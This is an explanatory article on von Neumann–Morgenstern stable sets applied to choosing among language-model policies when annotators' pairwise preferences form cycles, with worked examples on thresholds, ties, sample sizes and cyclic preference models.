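# Von Neumann–Morgenstern stable sets for choosing among policies when human preferences are cyclic

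## Cyclic preferences and the definition of a stable set

A von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set is a group of alternatives in which no member beats another member, and every alternative outside the group loses to at least one member. It offers a way to choose when pairwise comparison yields no single best alternative. The idea belongs to cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can secure by acting together, and dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they ask people to read two outputs and pick the better one. Those judgements can be cyclic, with people preferring the first model to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so that no model is best.

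### Policies, win rates and dominance

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A trained language model is one example. A deterministic policy always gives the same response, so for a fixed prompt one can treat a single response as a policy.

The people who compare outputs are annotators. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, let P(y, y′) be the share of annotators who prefer y, with ties counting half. The win rate between two policies π and π′ is an average of these shares. Draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, note the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and take the mean over all such draws:

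P(π, π′) = E[P(y, y′)], where y comes from π and y′ from π′.

The two win rates of a pair always add up to one, and a policy's win rate against itself is one half.

Policy x dominates policy y, written x ≻ y, when the win rate of x against y is above a stated threshold. The simplest threshold is one half, which requires a bare majority, while a higher threshold requires a supermajority. Either kind of threshold discards some information about the win rate. Under bare majority, for example, a win rate of 51 per cent counts the same as one of 95 per cent. The definition does not make dominance transitive, so x ≻ y and y ≻ z do not imply x ≻ z.

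### One score per response

The standard way of training on such comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not use the dominance relation at all. Developers first fit a reward model, a function r that attaches one number to each response. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of annotators who prefer y to y′ depends only on the two scores:

P(y, y′) = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(y′)).

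They then train the policy to maximise its expected score, minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model. The weight on the penalty is typically small. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), a fully optimised policy tends to put all its probability on the top-scoring response as this weight shrinks towards zero.

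Scores put responses in a line, and majorities need not form one. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in rotated orders:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majority preference is cyclic because a different pair of annotators forms the majority in each comparison.

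A reward function r that agreed with these majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which implies r(A) > r(A). No such function exists, so neither more data nor a bigger reward model would help. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair even though the actual splits are two to one.

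Liu and colleagues define a reward function as capturing majority preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. This requirement is weak because it ignores the size of the majorities and doesn't fix a formula for the reward, so Bradley–Terry is one special case. They prove that, for any finite set of three or more responses with no tied pair, such a reward function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

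The "only if" half follows from the argument just given for A, B and C, because scores that matched the preferences around a cycle would require some response to score higher than itself. For the other half, suppose there are no ties and no cycles. Then some response beats all the others. If none did, each response would lose to another, so we could start anywhere and keep moving to a response that beats the current one. Since the set is finite, we would eventually return to a response we had already visited, which would complete a cycle. We can then give the unbeaten response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the remaining responses.

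The no-tie condition holds when an odd number of annotators each give a strict ranking, because they cannot split evenly. Under this condition, every longer cycle contains a three-step cycle among its members, so the same paper can use a shortcut and search only for three-step cycles to find out whether a reward function can work. The shortcut can fail if ties are allowed, because a four-step cycle can then exist without any three-step cycle.

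Choosing can be easy even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, here renamed A, B, C and W. A beats B with a win rate of 0.51, B beats C with 0.51, and C beats A with 0.54. W beats A, B and C with win rates of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No reward function captures these preferences, but W is an easy choice because it is a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other candidate by majority. The choice is hard when the top candidates form a cycle and every candidate loses to at least one other.

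### The core and the stable set

Let X be the pool of candidates. The most obvious generalisation of a winner is the core, the set of candidates that nothing dominates:

core = {x ∈ X : there is no y ∈ X with y ≻ x}.

In the example with W, the core is {W}. For the three annotators with rotated rankings, the core is empty, so it contains no policy for a developer to deploy.

The stable set relaxes the demand. A subset S of X is stable if it meets two conditions:

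- Internal stability: there are no x, y ∈ S with x ≻ y. No member dominates another member.
- External stability: for every y ∈ X that is not in S, there is some x ∈ S with x ≻ y. Some member dominates each outsider.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also combine the two conditions into one equation: S = {x ∈ X : there is no y ∈ S with y ≻ x}. The core is defined the same way, except that the possible challengers y come from all of X instead of only from S.

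That one symbol makes the definition circular, since one has to know S already to work out what belongs to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, explaining that the conditions define a property that anyone can check for in a proposed set, but do not alone guarantee that such a set exists or is unique.

Every stable set contains the whole core, because a candidate that nothing dominates cannot be left outside the set. A single candidate forms a stable set exactly when it dominates all the others, which under bare majority means it is a Condorcet winner. In the example with W, every stable set must include W, and W beats everything else, so {W} is the only stable set.

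Much of the mathematics of stable sets comes from graph theory. Graph theorists draw candidates as points and dominance as arrows, and call a stable set a kernel. The direction of the arrows varies between texts. In Grinberg's *An introduction to graph theory* (2025), each point outside the kernel must have an arrow to some member of it, so arrows run from the beaten candidate to the winner. Liu and colleagues draw them the other way. *More on discrete convexity* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2024) traces the notion back further than is usual, to Charles Bouton's 1901 analysis of the game of Nim, and credits the 1944 book with extending it to arbitrary directed graphs. In Nim, the kernel consists of the positions a player wants to leave to the opponent. No move leads from one such position to another, and from any other position some move leads into the kernel.

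### What the authors meant by it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined stable sets for "imputations" rather than policies. An imputation is a way of dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. One imputation dominates another when some group of players all prefer the first and can enforce it together.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's simplest example has three players, any two of whom can gain by combining against the third. In an equivalent form, any two partners win one unit and have to agree on how to share it. Consider the three even splits (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Switching between them helps one player, hurts another and makes no difference to the third. No pair of players gains, so none of the three splits dominates another. Any other division leaves at least two players with less than ½, who would both do better by splitting the unit evenly between themselves. So the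 three even splits together form a stable set.

Every division in the set can be upset by one outside it. For example, players 1 and 3 can upset (½, ½, 0) by agreeing on (0.6, 0, 0.4), which is better for both. Players 2 and 3 can then upset that deal with (0, ½, ½), which is in the set. In general, a member of a stable set may lose to an outsider, provided another member beats that outsider. The 1944 book therefore describes stability as "a property of the system as a whole", because a candidate is stable only as part of a particular set.

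Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as an "accepted standard of behavior" in a society. Internal stability means that the standard is free of contradictions, because no conduct that conforms to it can overturn other conforming conduct. External stability means that people who hold to the standard can use it to discredit any departure from it. This interpretation assumes that people accept the standard. The same physical circumstances can support several standards that contradict one another, which they thought was realistic of social life.

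The mathematics of stable sets carries over completely to policies, because the two conditions involve only a set and a relation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the strength of chess players in a tournament as another example of a relation that lacks transitivity, and win rates between models are fairly similar. The interpretation transfers less well. Players who prefer one division to another can enforce it, whereas annotators enforce nothing and a developer makes the decision. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also said that they wanted to find where the "equilibrium of forces lies", and not what ought to happen. A developer who uses a stable set to decide which models to release is using a descriptive idea normatively, and needs a separate argument for doing so.

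The same book contains the much better-known expected-utility theorem, which is easy to confuse with the stable set because both are named after von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem concerns one person who can rank all events and all gambles between them, such as a cup of coffee for certain against a coin toss between tea and milk. If her preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can assign each event a number so that she always prefers the event with the higher number, and the number for a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its outcomes. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and they can exist only if her preferences contain no cycle. A reward function resembles this utility function because it also assigns one number to each alternative, whereas the stable set is for relations that no such numbers can represent.

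### Two small cycles

The three rotated rankings gave A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, and this cycle has no stable set. Sets with one policy fail external stability because {A} leaves C unbeaten, {B} leaves A unbeaten, and {C} leaves B unbeaten. The empty set also fails external stability because it has no member to beat any of the policies. Sets with two or three policies fail internal stability because at least one member beats another.

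Suppose four annotators rank four candidates, again with rotated rankings, as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of the four annotators prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A, which makes a four-step cycle. The annotators split two to two on the remaining pairs, A against C and B against D, so neither candidate in either pair dominates the other.

The set {A, C} is stable because its two members are tied, A beats B, and C beats D. The set {B, D} is also stable because its members are tied, B beats C, and D beats A. No other set is stable. A single candidate beats only one of the other three, and every other pair and every larger set includes two neighbours on the circle, one of which beats the other. A belongs to a stable set even though three out of four annotators prefer D to it, because C is also in the set and beats D.

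Both stable sets depend on the ties on the diagonals. If a fifth annotator ranks the candidates ABCD, A now beats C and B now beats D, each by three votes to two, while the four-step cycle remains. Every pair now has a winner, so a stable set could contain only one candidate, and that candidate would have to beat the other three. No candidate does, so the pool no longer has a stable set.

By 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern had found solutions in every game they had examined but had no general proof that one always exists. They wrote that a game without a solution would force a fundamental change in their theory. Their three-player game has a stable set, unlike the three-step cycle, because players can divide a unit in infinitely many ways, including three divisions that do not dominate one another. A finite pool of trained models may contain no such trio, but Richardson's theorem guarantees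 a stable set in any finite pool without odd cycles.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were less concerned about uniqueness, because they interpreted multiple solutions as different possible social orders. Multiple solutions are harder to accept for a developer who has to release a model. The sets {A, C} and {B, D} have no candidates in common, but each satisfies both conditions, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. The developer therefore has to check whether the pool has a stable set and, if it has more than one, use another criterion to choose between them.

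## Turning annotator comparisons into a dominance relation

The definition of a stable set takes the dominance relation as given, but annotators supply only individual judgements, each comparing two outputs for one prompt. To build the relation from these judgements, a developer has to decide what to compare, whose judgements to pool, how high to set the threshold for dominance, and how to record ties and pairs that nobody compared. These choices can determine whether the relation contains a cycle.

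### What to compare and whose judgements to pool

The candidates can be single responses to one prompt, and then each prompt has its own dominance relation and stable sets. They can also be whole policies, compared by their average win rate over many prompts. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines preferences at both levels, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) builds its relation over policies in the same way. A developer choosing which models to release needs the relation over policies, which depends on the mix of prompts. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, the mix determines which dominates, so the developer should choose the mix before looking at the results.

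Averaging over prompts can remove cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge in place of human annotators. In the four triples of models they examined closely, its judgements were intransitive on 4 to 8.5 per cent of the prompts. When they averaged over all the prompts, they found no cycle among any three of 20 models. Averaging can also create cycles, as the dice example below shows.

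The next choice is whose judgements to count. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment data set, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared responses, with instructions to rely only on their own opinions. Which response wins a majority depends partly on how many people the researchers hired in each country. Giving the five countries equal weight requires reweighting the judgements before computing win rates.

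Pooled comparisons also hide who disagrees with whom. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of annotator who made them, and that identifying these types requires rankings of at least three responses. A developer who suspects that the annotators fall into factions should therefore collect some full rankings and store the annotator and the prompt with every judgement.

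According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a single annotator typically labels each comparison because a second label would double the cost. The observed win rate between two responses is then either 0 or 1, and three labels from three different people can form a cycle. Such data is very weak evidence about the dominance relation on any one prompt, but it can still support a relation over policies, which averages over many prompts.

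### Thresholds, ties and missing pairs

With a threshold of one half, almost every pair in a real data set gets a winner. This is a drawback because a relation that decides every pair has a stable set only if there is a Condorcet winner. A higher threshold leaves close pairs undecided, but it has its own drawback, which we can work out once the sources of cycles are clear.

Ties need a rule too. In Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, voters can choose a winner, a tie, or a tie in which both answers are bad, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) notes. Let w be the share of comparisons that x wins, l the share it loses and t the share of ties. If ties count half, the win rate of x is

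½ + (w − l)/2.

If we discard ties, it becomes

½ + (w − l)/(2(1 − t)).

The two rules always agree on whether a policy's win rate is above or below one half. They can disagree at any higher threshold, because discarding ties moves the win rate further from one half. If 30 per cent of annotators prefer x, 10 per cent prefer y and 60 per cent see no difference, x has a win rate of 60 per cent when each tie counts as half a win and 75 per cent when ties are discarded. With a threshold of two thirds, x dominates y only if we discard ties.

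Discarding ties also changes the mix of prompts, because contexts where ties are more common lose weight in the pooled result (Alqithami 2026, *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*). Counting a tie as half a win for each policy avoids both problems. Ties between two bad answers should still be recorded separately, since a policy can belong to a stable set without being fit to release.

Some interfaces don't allow ties, which can create apparent differences between responses that people find equally acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged whether responses to each of 107 prompts were acceptable. On 79.4 per cent of the prompts, more than one response had the approval of at least two annotators. A forced choice between two such responses still produces a winner, perhaps on a minor point of style, and that result enters the dominance relation like any other.

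Pairs that nobody compared are a bigger problem than ties. Alqithami shows how much one missing pair can matter with a case in which annotators prefer a to b and b to c, but nobody has compared a with c. If a beats c, then a is the Condorcet winner and {a} is the only stable set. If c beats a, the three form a cycle and there is no stable set. Entering the missing pair as a tie makes {a, c} the only stable set, because neither member dominates the other and a beats b. That result is wrong whether a or c would have won the comparison. A missing pair should therefore stay marked as missing, and a developer should trust a stable set only if it remains stable however the missing pairs are filled in.

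### Where cycles come from

Munos and colleagues give an example, based on a classic puzzle about dice, in which three policies beat one another in a circle. The possible responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the higher number. Each policy picks one of its three numbers with equal probability:

| Policy | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
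| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A number from A and a number from B can be paired in nine equally likely ways. A wins five of these pairings, because its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's numbers. B wins five of nine against C, because its 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and its 8 beats all three of C's numbers. C wins five of nine against A, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat both the 2 and the 4. Each policy therefore beats the next in the cycle with a win rate of 5/9.

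Everyone in this example ranks the nine responses in the same order, and a reward function equal to the number itself captures those preferences. But that reward gives all three policies the same average score, 5, so it can't rank them. The cycle appears only when we compare policies that randomise, and it stops mattering if we add a policy that always answers 9, which beats all three.

The same table also produces a cycle if each policy gives one fixed response and the columns are three people who score it. Munos and colleagues use the numbers this way too. The scores reproduce the three rotated rankings of the Condorcet paradox, so each policy in the cycle now beats the next with a win rate of 2/3.

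Now let the columns be three prompts, all judged by one person. The arithmetic is the same, so averaging over the prompts produces a cycle at 2/3 even though the judge is consistent. On each prompt alone, one policy beats both of the others.

Finally, the columns can be three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. If one person prefers whichever response is better on two of the three, that person's preferences are cyclic even on a single prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) traces this example to an observation by Kenneth May in 1954 and distinguishes it from cycles that arise by aggregation.

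People may also change criteria from one comparison to the next. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, imagines an annotator who prefers a first sentence to a second and the second to a third because of their grammar, but prefers the third to the first because it reads more fluently. He warns that broad instructions, such as to judge "overall quality", make this more likely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares scores that the same person gave on similar prompts, and counts two scores as conflicting if they differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a data set of human feedback on language models, the median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of such pairs. Such inconsistency need not produce cycles, but it adds noise to every win rate.

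*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that even a single language model can behave like a group of people with different preferences. When its answers to repeated questions form a cycle, each answer may follow one of several transitive orderings, and the answers look incoherent only when aggregated.

The remedy for a cycle depends on its source. If it comes from mixing prompts, the developer can build a separate relation for each kind of prompt, and perhaps use a different model for each. If it comes from mixing criteria, annotators can judge one criterion at a time. If it comes from disagreement between people who each have a clear ranking, better data collection won't help. Choosing a set of several policies makes the most sense in this last case.

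### How common cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues, whose theorem linked cycles to the failure of reward functions, also calculated how likely cycles are. In their simplest model, called impartial culture, each annotator independently picks a ranking of n responses uniformly at random. With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

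The second model, the Luce model, lets some responses be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, draws a second choice from the rest in the same way, and continues until the ranking is complete. The exponential result still holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, but its constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of annotators.

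A cycle among some responses matters less if one response beats all the others, but the probability that such a response (a Condorcet winner) exists also tends to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and roughly as 1/n with large panels. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, established the rate for equally likely rankings and an odd number of annotators, and Liu and colleagues extended it to the Luce model, up to logarithmic factors.

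These results rest on strong assumptions. They treat annotators' rankings as independent given the weights, but real annotators read the same guidelines and notice the same factual errors, which correlates their rankings. The Luce model also excludes factions, since every annotator's ranking is drawn using the same weights. Finally, the bounds on the weights keep responses broadly similar in quality as the pool grows, which rules out pools where a few responses are far better than the rest.

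The cycles in the theorem appear because the number of annotators stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which cannot produce a cycle. If the weights all differ, a large enough panel judging a fixed set of responses would almost certainly rank them by weight. So if a developer regards the annotators as a sample of future users, most of the theorem's cycles would be sampling errors. They are real only if the panel itself is the group whose preferences count.

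Cycles are rarer with few candidates and many voters. Liu and colleagues considered three responses, which have six possible rankings, and randomly drew the share of annotators holding each ranking. About 6 per cent of the draws gave a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives the exact value of 1/16 for a large electorate in which all splits of voters among the rankings are equally likely.

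### How common cycles are in data

Random choice gives a baseline for measured rates of intransitivity. If a judge tosses a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a judge with no preferences is cyclic 25 per cent of the time. If ties are a third equally likely option, only 13 of the 27 outcomes are transitive by Amidei's count.

Evidence on cycles in human preferences is patchy. *TasteRoute* (2026) studies preferences among videos from 30 AI generators and reports that the majority relation was cyclic in 7 per cent of the pools. In its example, three annotators found every video acceptable, but each had a different favourite.

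*TASTE* (2026) collected designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 cases for each. Random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1 per cent of cases. The observed rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. Opposed factions would have raised the rate, so the pattern suggests a weak shared ordering with a lot of individual noise. If so, a larger panel would probably eliminate many of the observed cycles.

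*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of the elections in its collection, but in only 37 per cent of those that rank cities. The rate evidently depends heavily on the subject matter, so a rate measured on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

Intransitivity is easier to measure in language models used as judges. Xu and colleagues took instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for instruction-following, and asked a judge to compare the outputs of three models in pairs. Because these judges tend to favour an answer for its position, they showed each pair twice in each order and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 3.98 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.45 per cent when all three were close. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21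 to 23 per cent regardless of the gap in quality, which is close to the rate for random choices. When the researchers made only one call per comparison, with the order chosen at random, a few cycles also appeared between models when results were combined across instructions.

Both judges are now old models, and the gap between them suggests that better judges may have less cyclic preferences. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often human majority preferences are cyclic.

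The best-known data on human comparisons of whole models come from Chatbot Arena. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that three early open models in these data (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy) violate weak stochastic transitivity. This property requires that if x wins at least half its comparisons with y, and y at least half with z, then x wins at least half with z. But 20 models contain 1,140 triples, so a search could easily find a violation by chance. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides a formal test of the property. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that, on Arena data, statistical models that allow intransitive win rates predict new votes hardly any better than models that don't. This is fairly strong evidence against large cycles between whole models, at least in a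 pool with a wide range of quality.

A developer's shortlist tends to contain models of similar quality, and Xu and colleagues found intransitivity to be most common among such models. Mixing criteria raises the rate further. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats language models as candidates and measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. A subject counts if it has even one such cycle, so the figure overstates how likely a typical triple of models is to be cyclic.

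Published preference data may also contain fewer cycles than the original judgements. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for labels that form cycles and corrects them or reduces their weight before training a reward model. This makes sense for fitting a reward function, but measuring dominance requires the original labels.

### What a supermajority removes

A higher threshold can rule out some cycles, provided each annotator has a transitive ranking. Consider a cycle of k comparisons: x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, and so on until xₖ beats x₁. A single ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of these comparisons, because agreeing with all k would put x₁ above itself. If we average over annotators, the k win rates therefore add up to at most k − 1. The smallest win rate is then at most (k − 1)/k, so a threshold above this value rules out cycles of length k.

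Every link in a cycle of dominance must be above the threshold. A threshold of 2/3 therefore excludes all three-step cycles, but excluding four-step cycles requires 3/4, and five-step cycles 4/5. No lower thresholds would work, because k annotators with rotated rankings reach these values on every link of a k-step cycle. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* gives the value of 2/3 for three rotated rankings, and credits a 1964 paper by Usiskin with the general question of how strong a cycle's links can be.

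A threshold of 2/3 can produce a dominance relation that has no stable set. For example, if five annotators give the rankings ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, each candidate beats the next one in the cycle with a win rate of 4/5, and the one after that with 3/5. Only the 4/5 wins meet the threshold, so each candidate dominates only the next. A stable set cannot contain two neighbours, because one dominates the other, so it can have at most two candidates. These dominate at most two others, which leaves at least one candidate outside the set undominated.

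The argument works whenever the win rates are averages over cases and the candidates have a transitive ranking in each case. A case can be a person, a prompt or one roll of the dice. The argument fails when individual annotators have cyclic preferences. If every annotator prefers whichever response is better on two criteria out of three, each link in the resulting cycle can have a win rate of 100 per cent, and no threshold will remove it. Win rates that rest on a single label can also produce such a cycle.

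Raising the threshold leaves more pairs undecided. With three rotated rankings, all the win rates in the cycle are exactly 2/3, so at that threshold nothing dominates anything and the only stable set is {A, B, C}, which rules nothing out. Even a Condorcet winner can stop being the only member of the stable set. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, W beat A, B and C with win rates of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. At a threshold of 0.515, W no longer dominates C, and the stable set grows from {W} to {W, C}. Excluding every possible cycle among 12 candidates would require a threshold of 11/12, a level that few pairs of competitive models are likely to reach.

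### How many comparisons it takes

Noise can create a cycle when the true preferences have none. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and annotators prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent of the time, and therefore A to C about 69 per cent of the time. If a different random annotator labels each pair once, the three labels form a cycle about 22 per cent of the time. Noise can also hide a real cycle. In the dice example, with 101 comparisons for each pair, the majority matches the true direction of each link with a probability of about 0.87, so all three links are correct only about two-thirds of the time.

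Alqithami gives a bound on the chance of such errors. Suppose there are n candidates and m independent comparisons for each pair, and let Δ be the smallest distance between any true win rate and one half. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an observed win rate misses the true one by Δ or more is at most 2exp(−2mΔ²). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and adding up their chances of error gives

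probability that at least one pair points the wrong way ≤ n(n − 1)exp(−2mΔ²).

For 12 candidates and a smallest margin of 0.1, which means that every pair splits at least 60 to 40, 394 comparisons per pair bring this below 5 per cent. The margin matters far more than the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Smallest margin Δ | Comparisons per pair | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 | 394 | 26,004 |
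| 24 | 0.10 | 466 | 128,616 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 1,576 | 104,016 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 9,849 | 650,034 |

The public Chatbot Arena data in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation* contain 32,980 comparisons among 20 models, or about 174 per pair on average. With 174 comparisons for every pair, the bound guarantees the whole relation only if no pair is closer than about 66 to 34. The true risk is often lower, because the bound adds up the worst case for every pair. But the bound assumes that the comparisons within a pair are independent. If a few annotators or prompts account for many of them, the effective number is smaller.

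No number of comparisons can establish an exact tie under bare majority. If two candidates are truly level, 400 comparisons without individual ties split evenly only about 4 per cent of the time, and otherwise one candidate appears to dominate. This matters because the stable sets {A, C} and {B, D} of the four-step cycle both depended on ties. A supermajority threshold solves the problem by counting a range of win rates around one half as ties. The same bound applies if Δ is the smallest distance from any win rate to either the threshold or one minus the threshold. In the four-step cycle, the links had win rates of 0.75 and the other pairs were tied at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, Δ is 0.1, and 275 comparisons per pair recover the whole relation, ties included, with 95 per cent confidence.

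A developer doesn't know Δ in advance, but in practice can put a confidence interval around each observed win rate, widened to account for the number of pairs. With 12 candidates and 394 comparisons per pair, the intervals extend 0.1 to either side. If a pair's interval contains the threshold or one minus the threshold, the pair is unresolved, and the developer should treat it as missing, not as a tie.

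### Preference models that can represent cycles

When comparisons for every pair would cost too much, a developer can train a model to predict the win rates. A Bradley–Terry reward model is a poor choice because its predictions never contain a cycle. A pair model instead takes both responses as input and predicts which one annotators will prefer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note two drawbacks of pair models. The number of predictions needed to compare K responses grows with K², and a prediction can change when the two responses swap places.

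Their alternative, the General Preference Model, represents each response y as a list of numbers, a vector v(y), and computes a score for each pair:

s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ R v(y′), with P(y, y′) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(y, y′))).

R is a fixed matrix chosen so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, which makes the two win rates of a pair sum to 1. The model needs to process each response only once. In two dimensions, the score is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three responses whose vectors have length one and are spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle, each beating the next about 70 per cent of the time. With enough dimensions, the model can represent any pattern of win rates strictly between 0 and 1, and Bradley–Terry is a special case.

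Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness. In two dimensions, a response can beat only those that lie within half a turn of it in one direction, so no response can beat all the members of a cycle that surrounds it. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of them some cycle leaves no room for a winner above it. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward to the cyclic term:

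s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′),

where W plays the same role as R. A response with a high enough reward now beats everything, however complicated the cycle beneath it.

Both groups show that their models can learn cycles, but they built the cycles themselves. Huang and colleagues took prompts with four responses, each rated on several dimensions, and used the ratings to construct a three-step cycle with a fourth response above it. Their model learned this structure faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model did. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model picks the best of several responses, their model beat the strongest alternative by 1.23 percentage points with one base model and by 0.85 with another. These gains are small, and in one of the four configurations they tested, removing a design feature meant to keep the cyclic part separate raised the score by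 0.58 points. The benchmark also tests whether a model can pick a correct answer, which is a different skill from predicting a cyclic majority.

Together with the Arena result, where models of this type predicted new votes hardly any better, this leaves little reason to trust a cycle that appears only in a model's predictions. Bradley–Terry cannot represent real cycles, but a flexible model can produce false ones by fitting noise. Before using a predicted cycle to build a dominance relation, a developer should collect fresh comparisons for the pairs in it. For a three-step cycle in which each policy beats the next 60 per cent of the time, the sampling bound requires 240 comparisons per pair, or 720 in all.

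## Testing for and computing a stable set in a finite pool

Under bare majority, searching for a stable set usually amounts to searching for a Condorcet winner. A tournament is a relation that decides every pair one way or the other, as in the earlier example with a fifth annotator. A stable set in a tournament can have only one member, which has to dominate everything else. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*, suggest that this may be why stable sets have had little attention in social choice theory, where most work on pairwise majorities assumes a tournament.

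Under bare majority, almost every pair of policies in real data has a winner. If every pair has one, the majority relation is a tournament, and a tournament has a stable set only when it has a Condorcet winner. A developer who turns to stable sets because there is no Condorcet winner will therefore find no stable set in a tournament either. Stable sets help with cycles only if some pairs are undecided, which in practice requires a threshold above one half.

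### Five policies

Suppose annotators have compared five policies. Each entry is the win rate of the policy on the left against the policy at the top:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.36 | – | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.37 | – | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.34 | – | 0.55 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – |

At a threshold of 0.5, every pair has a winner. A loses to D, B loses to A, C loses to A and B, D loses to B and C, and E loses to everyone. No policy beats the other four, so there is no stable set.

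At a threshold of 0.51, B no longer dominates D, and this one undecided pair changes the answer. B and D are now the only two policies that can belong to a stable set together. The set {B, D} is stable because D dominates A, and B dominates C and E. It is the only stable set because no single policy dominates all the others.

D belongs to this set even though C beats it with a win rate of 0.66, the highest in the pool. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) explains that a defeat should count against a candidate only if the winner is itself stable. C is not stable because B dominates it.

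The same check works for any pool with few undecided pairs. We can list the groups in which every pair is undecided, including single policies, and check whether in any of them each policy outside the group is dominated by at least one policy inside it.

### Pools without cycles

At a threshold of 0.635, only three win rates are high enough for dominance: A over B, A over E, and C over D. This relation has no cycle. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that every such finite pool has exactly one stable set, which a simple procedure finds:

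1. Put every undominated candidate into the stable set.
2. Delete these candidates and everything they dominate.
3. Repeat with the remaining candidates until none are left.

In the example, nothing dominates A or C, so both belong to the stable set. A dominates B and E, and C dominates D, so those three are excluded and the stable set is {A, C}.

At a threshold of 0.62, the procedure takes two rounds, because B now dominates C. Only A is undominated at first, so A joins the set and removes B and E. With B gone, no remaining policy dominates C, so C joins the set and removes D. The result is {A, C} again.

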